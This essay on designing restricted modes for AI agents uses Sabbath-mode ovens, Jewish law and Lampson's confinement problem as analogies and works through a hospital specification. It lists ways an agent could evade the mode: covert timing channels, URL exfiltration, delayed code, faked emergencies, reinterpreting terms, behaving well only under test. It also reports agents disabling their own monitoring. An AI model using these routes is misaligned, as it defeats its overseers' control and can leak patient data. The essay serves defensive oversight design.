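A restriction can also create a danger. Many ovens turn themselves off after 12 or 24 hours, which Cohen (2020), in *Ovens with Sabbath Mode*, attributes to saving energy, preventing fires or both. The manual in ManualsLib's *Oven Cooking* calls the 12-hour shutoff a "safety feature" for people who leave the oven on by accident. Sabbath mode disables this shutoff because an oven switched on at 17:00 on Friday would otherwise turn off at 05:00 on Saturday and be cold by lunch.

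Manufacturers replace the shutoff in different ways. The oven in the ManualsLib manual leaves Sabbath mode after 72 hours, six times the usual limit. The ovens in Sub-Zero Wolf's *M Series Oven Sabbath Mode* stay on until someone turns them off by hand, which an observant owner may not normally do on the Sabbath. Cohen advises turning an oven off before the Sabbath even if it has the mode, because of a dispute about opening the door of a hot oven. Turning it off also removes the fire risk.

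Even a 72-hour limit can be too short. When a two-day festival runs straight into a Sabbath, the restrictions last from sunset on the first evening until nightfall three days later. That is slightly more than 72 hours, so the mode would end just before the Sabbath did. An operator who sets an agent's mode to expire automatically should leave a margin for work that overruns.

Sabbath mode doesn't remove every protection. STAR-K notes that most ovens stay off after a power failure, for safety. The ManualsLib model comes back in Sabbath mode but with the heat off, and starts a new 72-hour period. An agent's harness should similarly restore the restrictions after a crash without restarting the task. But it should keep the original end time, or repeated crashes could prolong the mode indefinitely.

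### Three designs for emergencies

Read-only mode can take away a safety function in the same way. Suppose a company relies on an agent to watch its servers at night and deal with simple faults, and one night the agent is in read-only mode. At 03:00, it finds a runaway process writing 2 gigabytes a minute to a disk with 90 gigabytes free, so the disk will be full at 03:45. It also finds one of the company's secret keys on a public website. It cannot stop the process or revoke the key.

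The operator could plan for this in three ways:

| Design | Runaway process | Leaked key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | The disk fills at 03:45 unless a person responds to the agent's report | The key works until a person revokes it | The agent can't prevent harm that it has already found |
| Protective actions approved beforehand | The harness pauses the process at 03:35, when free space falls to 20 gigabytes | The harness disables the key, if its owner has agreed to this | Nobody can list every emergency |
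| Release by a named person | The engineer on call lets the agent pause this process | She lets the agent disable this key | She may be asleep |

The first design is the easiest to test, since any write is a violation. It suits an agent working on a copy, or on a system that has other protections.

A list of protective actions should contain only steps that stop the damage and are easy to reverse. Pausing a process is better than killing it, and disabling a key is better than deleting it. Each entry needs an exact target and trigger, because even a protective action can do harm. If an online shop uses a leaked key to take payments, disabling the key stops all sales.

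The agent must not control the trigger. If the harness pauses a process whenever free space falls below 20 gigabytes, the agent could trigger the pause by filling the disk. It is safer to have a separate program do the pausing, whether or not the agent is running, and to cap the agent's own storage. The pause is then not an effect of the agent, just as a scheduled backup isn't, so the agent's mode needs no exception.

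With release by a named person, the agent describes the problem and the engineer grants a narrow permission, such as pausing process 4121 until 03:30. Everything else stays forbidden, and the permission expires automatically. Of the three designs, only this one can deal with an emergency nobody foresaw.

### Why the agent should not decide

In a fourth design, the agent would leave the mode whenever it judged the situation serious enough. When emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate agent would usually do this by mistake. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a real emergency, and the agent recognizes 95% of these but also mistakes 2% of ordinary runs for emergencies. In 100,000 runs, it would leave the mode correctly 95 times and mistakenly 1,998 times, so fewer than 5% of its exits would be justified. If the agent could only raise an alarm, an engineer would get about 21 false alarms for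 each real one, which is a nuisance but much better than 1,998 unauthorized changes.

An agent also has a reason to find emergencies, because an exception lets it finish its task. In that respect, it is more like the owner of the burning house than the calm neighbour. An attacker could fake an emergency too, by planting a warning in a log that customers will lose their data unless the agent acts immediately.

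Another distinction in Shneur Zalman's code applies well to agents. If a non-Jew comes to put out the fire on his own initiative, the owner doesn't have to stop him, because the non-Jew can weigh his own interests and is acting for his own benefit. But if a child tries to put it out, people must stop him, even if his father is absent, because the child is probably trying to please his father and lacks the judgment to decide for himself. An agent that stops a process because it is sure its operator would want this is also acting on a guess about someone else's wishes.

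When a life may be in danger, Sabbath law lets whoever is present decide to act without first finding a rabbi. This is a good reason never to let a restricted mode disable anything that protects life. A hospital's alarms and a factory's emergency stops should work independently of the agent, and the agent should always be able to call for help. A defender of the fourth design could cite the same rule, but it doesn't justify letting the agent decide when a database needs restarting.

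### Ending the mode

Only the user can take Posit's assistant out of its read-only Ask mode. If the assistant needs to make a change, Posit has it suggest that the user leave the mode first. To apply this rule, a harness has to distinguish the user's commands from text that the agent wrote or read. A log line containing "read-only mode has ended" should have no effect.

The command to end the mode also has to be explicit. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An instruction like "Get the server working again" should therefore not end a read-only mode, even if it comes from the right person. The command should name the restriction it lifts, the system it covers and the time it expires.

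Some exceptions may need a second person's approval. According to *Medicine and Jewish Law*, a patient's own sense of needing a relative's company is enough to override a rabbinic Sabbath prohibition. To override a biblical one, a health professional or family member usually has to attest that the company reduces the danger to the patient's life. An operator could similarly let one engineer approve pausing a process but require two to approve deleting data.

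Engineers also need a standard for what counts as an emergency. Rabbi Auerbach considered when police work justifies breaking the Sabbath if the danger isn't yet present. Yeshivat Har Etzion's article on his answer, *Conduct on Weekdays as a Standard for Pikuach Nefesh*, gives a useful test in its title (*pikuach nefesh* means saving life). For a server, the test would be whether anyone would wake an engineer for the same fault on a night when the agent was unrestricted.

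Tightening a restriction needs fewer safeguards than loosening it, so any monitor should be able to stop the agent, but only a named person should be able to let it continue. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry a stopped run automatically. The person responsible should first compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do, because stopping a run does not undo its earlier actions.

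### When nobody answers

The strongest objection to relying on a named person is that she may be unreachable when minutes matter. A thief could use the leaked key long before she wakes up. Calling several people helps. If three engineers each have an independent 80% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance that none of them does is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the chances may not be independent. The fault that brought down the server could also have brought down the system that sends the alerts, so the alerts should use a separate service.

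Silence must not count as consent, or the agent would only have to ask when everyone was asleep. The operator should instead decide in advance which actions can't wait. Let p be the chance that the trigger reflects a real emergency, w the chance that nobody answers in time, L the loss that the action would prevent, and c the cost of taking it by mistake. Compared with waiting for a person, approving the action beforehand is worthwhile if

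p · w · L > (1 − p) · c.

The left side is the expected saving when nobody answers, and the right side is the expected cost of false alarms that a person would have caught. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer can differ between two actions:

| Action | p | w | L | c | Expected saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a leaked key | 0.9 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 | $200 |
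| Restart a slow database | 0.3 | 0.2 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $300 | $2,800 |

The operator should authorize the agent in advance to disable the key, but leave the restart to a person. The objection is therefore a good argument for a short list of protective actions, but not for letting the agent judge when to make an exception. Some emergencies that aren't on the list will still happen when nobody answers, and an unrestricted agent might have prevented the damage. An operator who can't accept that risk should have someone awake while the mode is on.

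That person must also feel free to act. Shneur Zalman writes that if people want to do penance for putting out a fire that might have endangered life, others should not let them, so that they won't hesitate at the next fire. If a company reprimands an engineer for lifting a restriction over what turns out to be a false alarm, she is likely to wait too long the next time.

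## A worked specification, tested against evasion

Suppose a hospital's appointment system has started double-booking. Since Monday, about 30 patients a day have arrived to find someone else in their slot. The hospital wants an agent to look for the cause between 18:00 and 06:00 without altering appointments, contacting patients or revealing anything about them. The agent needs a no-side-effects mode because even its searches must not slow the booking page or show the software's supplier which patients it looked up.

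At 17:30, the hospital copies the appointment software, its database and its logs to a separate machine, replacing patients' names, phone numbers and reasons for visiting with random codes. The agent and its language model both run on this machine, because an outside model provider would receive everything the agent read. A second program, the collector, sends the live system the same twelve queries every ten minutes, such as how many slots are free and how long a booking takes. It passes the results to the agent, which can't choose the queries or their timing.

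### The ten clauses

| Clause | The agent may not | What the clause allows | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundary and observers | Make any difference that patients, clinic staff, the supplier or outsiders could notice | Changing anything on its own machine, which the hospital erases afterwards, and informing the engineer on duty | The machine's only links are the collector's feed coming in and a message queue going out |
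| 2. Permitted residues | Leave any other trace, however small | 864 log lines in a fixed format and 1% of the live system's processor time, but no charges | The collector's timetable and a processor limit |
| 3. Tools | Call anything on the live system; three refused calls end the run | Searching the copied records, running the copied software, writing programs and starting sub-agents | The harness, and a machine with no credentials for the live system |
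| 4. Outbound addresses | Contact any address | Reading the supplier's 400-page manual, which the hospital has downloaded | The machine has no route to the internet |
| 5. Preset jobs | Create, trigger, delay or cancel a live job | Jobs that people approved before 18:00 run as usual | No live job reads the agent's files |
| 6. Requests to others | Ask any other person or outside program to act | Three questions and one report to the engineer | The queue shows text on her screen, and no program reads it |
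| 7. Staged effects | Hold a live slot, or prepare a change that releases itself | A proposed repair in a file, with test results | Only the engineer can copy the file out, and colleagues then review it |
| 8. Protective exceptions | Take emergency action itself | One alarm to the engineer, at any time | A separate program pauses online booking after 20 double bookings in an hour |
| 9. Exit and interpretation | End the mode, or settle an unclear term in its own favour | Asking the engineer what a term means | Only two named engineers can use the switch, and the harness stops the agent at 06:00 |
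| 10. Records | Read, alter or delete the audit log | Notes of its own in the report | The harness writes the log to storage that the agent can't reach |

The agent asks twelve questions in each of the night's 72 ten-minute intervals, which produces the 864 log lines in clause 2. As Fielding notes, a server may log identical requests separately, so the log grows even though the questions never change. The lines look the same whatever the agent has found, so the supplier learns only that the hospital is monitoring its system.

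Clause 5 covers the live system, but the copy has scheduled jobs too. One of them texts patients the day before a visit, and it would try to do so as soon as someone started the copy. The hospital therefore removes that job before the run. If the hospital forgets, the copy still can't text anyone, because it has no phone numbers and no connection for sending messages.

Clause 7 forbids holding a slot because a hold takes effect immediately. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list a hold that expires as one way to control an effect before it becomes final. But in the booking process defined by FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, a hold marks the slot as busy for all participants. As with the hotel reservation that an agent later cancels, releasing the hold would not help a patient who had already found the slot taken and booked an appointment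 three weeks after it. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for a reversal that leaves an outsider's reaction in place. An outbox like Cordon's can't prevent this, since a hold works only if everyone can see it.

The alarm in clause 8 is for findings that can't wait, such as an urgent referral that the fault has left without an appointment.

For clause 10, the hospital could follow Jin and colleagues, whose harness records a permission decision for every attempted call, plus a start and an end for every call that runs. Investigators can then look for calls that have a recorded start but no end. The log also shows which records the agent searched, so only two people may read it, and the hospital deletes it after 90 days.

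### Forbidden acts, permitted acts and purposes

The hospital could have tried to write its rule in one sentence. It could list what the agent must not do: "Don't create, change or cancel appointments, and don't message patients." It could list what the agent may do: "Only search the copied records and run the copied software." Or it could state a purpose: "Find the cause of the double bookings without disturbing patients' care." Each version gets some cases wrong:

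| What the agent does | Forbidden list | Permitted list | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a live slot to reproduce the fault | Allows it, because nobody listed holds | Blocks it | Depends on whether the agent realizes that patients will see the slot as taken |
| Works out which patient a code stands for | Allows it | Allows it, because it only takes searching | Forbids it, because the investigation doesn't need it |
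| Cancels the duplicate bookings | Blocks it | Blocks it | Arguably allows it, since it saves patients a wasted journey |
| Runs a harmless new analysis program | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it |

The forbidden list misses any action that nobody thought to include. The permitted list avoids that problem, but it blocks some useful work and doesn't prevent harm done by permitted means. A purpose covers cases that nobody foresaw, but the agent has to judge them, and a harness can't check whether a search serves an investigation.

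Sabbath law combines a list of forbidden kinds of work, the 39 melakhot, with a purpose. Nachmanides invoked that purpose to argue against a Sabbath that follows the list but is empty of rest. *SPA* (2026), which proposes information-flow controls for agents, describes a different trade-off. Policies written for individual tools can express constraints that a single rule about where data may flow cannot, but the protection depends on every policy being correct and complete.

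For the hospital, the harness should enforce the permitted list. The prompt should state the purpose, which the agent may use only to narrow its permissions. The agent may decline a permitted search that would needlessly expose a patient, but it may not cancel a booking because doing so seems to serve patients. A forbidden list is still useful as a set of test cases, since the other rules should prevent every action on it.

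### Lampson's confinement problem

Clause 1 is hard to satisfy completely, because programs that share a resource can signal to each other through it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the classic statement of this difficulty. A customer wants to run someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on her confidential data, and she needs to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner.

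Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could remember the data until its owner next uses it, save a file in the owner's directory or send a message. Others use things that the program needs or the system provides for good reasons:

- The owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode information in the amount.
- Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open. A program that may only read can therefore signal by opening and closing a file, because the owner's program can detect whether the file is in use.
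- The program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and other programs will run faster or slower as a result. Lampson points out that such a signal can get through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, a channel that nobody intended for communication. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that these channels are typically side effects of trusted software working properly. Often there is no bug to fix, because a machine that several programs share slows down when one of them is busy.

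Under Lampson's rule of total isolation, the program calls no other program. This is enough to confine it, but impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. A looser rule lets it call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. Lampson also proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the remaining channels. For example, she could calculate the bill herself from published prices, and the owner could accept or refuse it. To mask the effect on speed, the system might have to slow the program down or read from the disk unnecessarily.

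He acknowledged that this could take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting a channel's capacity instead, which would take fewer. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to a summary in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the other channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

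The hospital's design uses most of these ideas. The separate machine comes close to total isolation, and the sub-agents on it have the same restrictions as the agent. The collector is a form of masking, because its twelve questions are the same whatever the agent has read. The report corresponds to the bill, except that the hospital can't work out the report itself, which is why it needs the agent.

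### Why a small leak can do great harm

Even the alarm can carry information. The agent may raise it in any of the 72 ten-minute intervals or not at all, so someone watching for the engineer to arrive could distinguish 73 cases, or log₂(73) ≈ 6.2 bits.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how many bits can leak need not limit harm when the sender can reason. An ordinary program that leaks has no particular reason to leak the most damaging fact, but a capable agent can pick it out, and a receiver with the same general knowledge may guess which fact the signal refers to. A single bit is then enough to reveal whether a patient has a certain diagnosis.

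A limit on capacity therefore guarantees limited harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't reason strategically, the two sides have too little in common to settle on a damaging fact, or the limit is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. The third condition can't be met for a yes-or-no diagnosis if the agent can send even one bit, and the hospital can't easily verify the other two.

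Controlling what the agent reads can give more protection. The hospital replaces names and reasons for visiting before the run, because an agent can't leak a diagnosis it has never seen. The protection is incomplete, since a series of weekly appointments may suggest a particular treatment. Replacing names can also hide the fault, for instance if the system double-books only patients with an apostrophe in their surname. The engineer would then have to run the copied software on invented patients with such names.

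### Seven kinds of evasion

Mislabelled tools can cause evasion that nobody intended. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. Of 19,200 tools, 9.93% didn't match their descriptions, and 35% of the servers offered at least one such tool. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly one tool in 40 overall. One tool was described as converting a PDF locally but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was described as querying a salaries database "safely" but ran any command it received and made the changes permanent.

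The booking process in FHIR could lead to the same mistake. A request for available appointments sounds like a search, but the system handling it may create new appointments with the status "proposed". Clause 3 covers this kind of evasion because all of the agent's tools work on the copy, where an unexpected write does no harm.

The remaining risk comes from the collector, which does reach the live system. The hospital can give it a credential in the format of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which has separate letters for creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching. A credential ending in "Slot.rs" permits only reading and searching slots. It wouldn't prevent a write that the server makes by itself while answering, so engineers have to check each of the twelve questions on a test system. Automated checking helps but isn't complete, as Shi and colleagues' checker found 97% of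 the mismatches in a sample of real tools.

An unlisted channel is a route to the outside that nobody considered when writing the specification. Clause 1 still forbids its use, because the clause describes a result and doesn't name routes. But the harness can block only the routes that engineers know about. For example, the agent's machine may share a storage unit with the booking system, or a network cable that slows when both are busy. According to Millen (1987), methods that trace information through individual program variables have found covert channels, though they often report leaks that don't exist. A hospital could use such a method on the collector, but using it on every system in the building would hardly be practical.

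Clauses 5 and 7 deal with delayed effects. The hospital erases the agent's machine after the run, no live job reads its files, and nothing leaves automatically when the mode ends. The proposed repair could still have a delayed effect, because if it contains a line that does nothing until the first of next month, the engineer may approve it after a successful test. Running the repaired copy with its clock set forward through the coming year would catch simple cases, but not a line that waits for some event other than a date.

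Clause 1 covers unlikely effects as fully as certain ones, so the agent can't evade it by making an effect uncertain. As with the KosherSwitch, repeated attempts can turn a small chance into near certainty, so clause 3 ends the run after three refusals. This limit counts only attempts that the harness recognizes and refuses. If a permitted program disturbs the live system through a shared storage unit once in a thousand runs, the harness refuses nothing and the count stays at zero.

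Clause 6 restricts requests to other parties. The agent can reach only the engineer, and no program reads what it sends her. It may start sub-agents, but they work on the same machine through the same harness, and in Jin and colleagues' system the log also records which agent started which. The remaining risk is that the agent talks the engineer into a bad change, for example with an accurate but selective report.

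The sixth kind, sending information out through a read, is the reason clause 4 allows no outbound addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain private data, which the site receives as soon as the agent opens the link. A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's agents open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found it in public. For other addresses, OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the system either blocks the request or shows the user what information it would send and asks for confirmation.

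This is a sensible rule for an assistant that has to browse, but the choice of which public pages to visit can carry information, as the order of the 200 company records could. If the hospital's agent could make 30 visits to pages in the supplier's 400-page online manual, it could send 30 × log₂(400) ≈ 259 bits, or about 32 characters. With a downloaded manual, it can send none. The risk returns if the agent asks for a page that isn't in the manual. The engineer should find that page herself rather than open an address the agent has written.

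Reinterpreting the mode's terms is harder to block, because it happens in the agent's reasoning. The agent might decide that the receptionists' training system isn't "live", or that the mode is meant to protect patients, so it can't forbid a repair that helps them. Mythos 5 did something similar when it reasoned that real people were part of an exercise. Clause 9 leaves interpretation to the engineers, and the agent's machine has no credentials for either system, whatever the agent calls them.

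Some terms still depend on the agent's judgment. The agent decides whether a finding is urgent enough for the alarm, and it could describe a routine fault as an emergency so that the engineer acts before reading the evidence. The log would show this only after the engineer had acted.

### The acceptance test

Before using the mode on the live system, the hospital can test clause 1 by comparing what observers see with and without the agent:

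1. Build two identical test systems, set their clocks alike, and replay the same recorded night of bookings, cancellations and logins to both.
2. Do this several times without the agent to learn how much the two systems differ anyway.
3. Connect the agent, its machine and the collector to one of the systems, and replay the night again.
4. Record what each observer in clause 1 would see, including the slots on offer, messages, loading times, staff screens and the supplier's logs.
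5. Remove the residues that clause 2 permits, then compare. If the systems differ by more than they did in step 2, the mode has failed.

The hospital should also check that the test works, for instance by having someone secretly hold one slot for ten seconds or add a twentieth of a second to every booking. If the comparison misses these changes, passing the test is weak evidence that the agent has no side effects.

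A second test checks for leaks. Both systems now have an agent, and their live parts are identical, but the agents' copies contain different patient histories. This tests noninterference, with the histories as the secret input. If the observers' views differ more than usual, information about the patients is leaking. The mode could fail the first test and pass this one if the agent slowed the booking page by the same amount whatever it read.

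In some runs, testers should tell the agent to try to cause an effect, as they would when measuring how much control a mode leaves the agent.

Neither test can rule out rare effects. An effect that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 runs, and 300 twelve-hour runs take 15 days even with ten pairs of test systems. Both tests also miss effects that appear after the recording stops and effects on anyone whose view was not recorded.

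The recorded patients are a less obvious weakness, because they can't react. If the agent made a slot look busy, a real patient would choose another time, and her choice would affect the next patient. A recorded patient still clicks on the same slot and gets an error. The test would detect the busy slot but couldn't show how serious the consequences would have been for real patients.

Outside services are another gap. The test systems need a substitute for the company that delivers text messages, and the substitute can't show what the real company stores. Trofimov and Novikov argue more generally that if a tool's interface provides no evidence, nobody can verify whether an effect happened exactly once, survived a cancellation or reached an outsider. They examined the labels on 98,291 tools and found that the standard ones give only coarse hints. Those labels can't fully express any of the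 capabilities needed to exclude the eight kinds of failure that the two describe.

An agent may also hide a deliberate signal in ordinary variation. Loading times fluctuate, so two sets of times could look equally random to the testers even if one contains a message for someone who knows the code. Schroeder de Witt cites research showing that, under strong assumptions, capable agents can build channels that a passive monitor can't practically detect. An agent that recognizes the test might also behave well until it is over. Passing the test is therefore better evidence against accidental effects than against deliberate ones.

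As with a certified oven, a pass applies only to the version tested, so the hospital should suspend the mode after every update until the new version passes. If an update caused queries about free slots to create proposed appointments, the collector would start changing the live system even though nobody had changed the agent or the specification.
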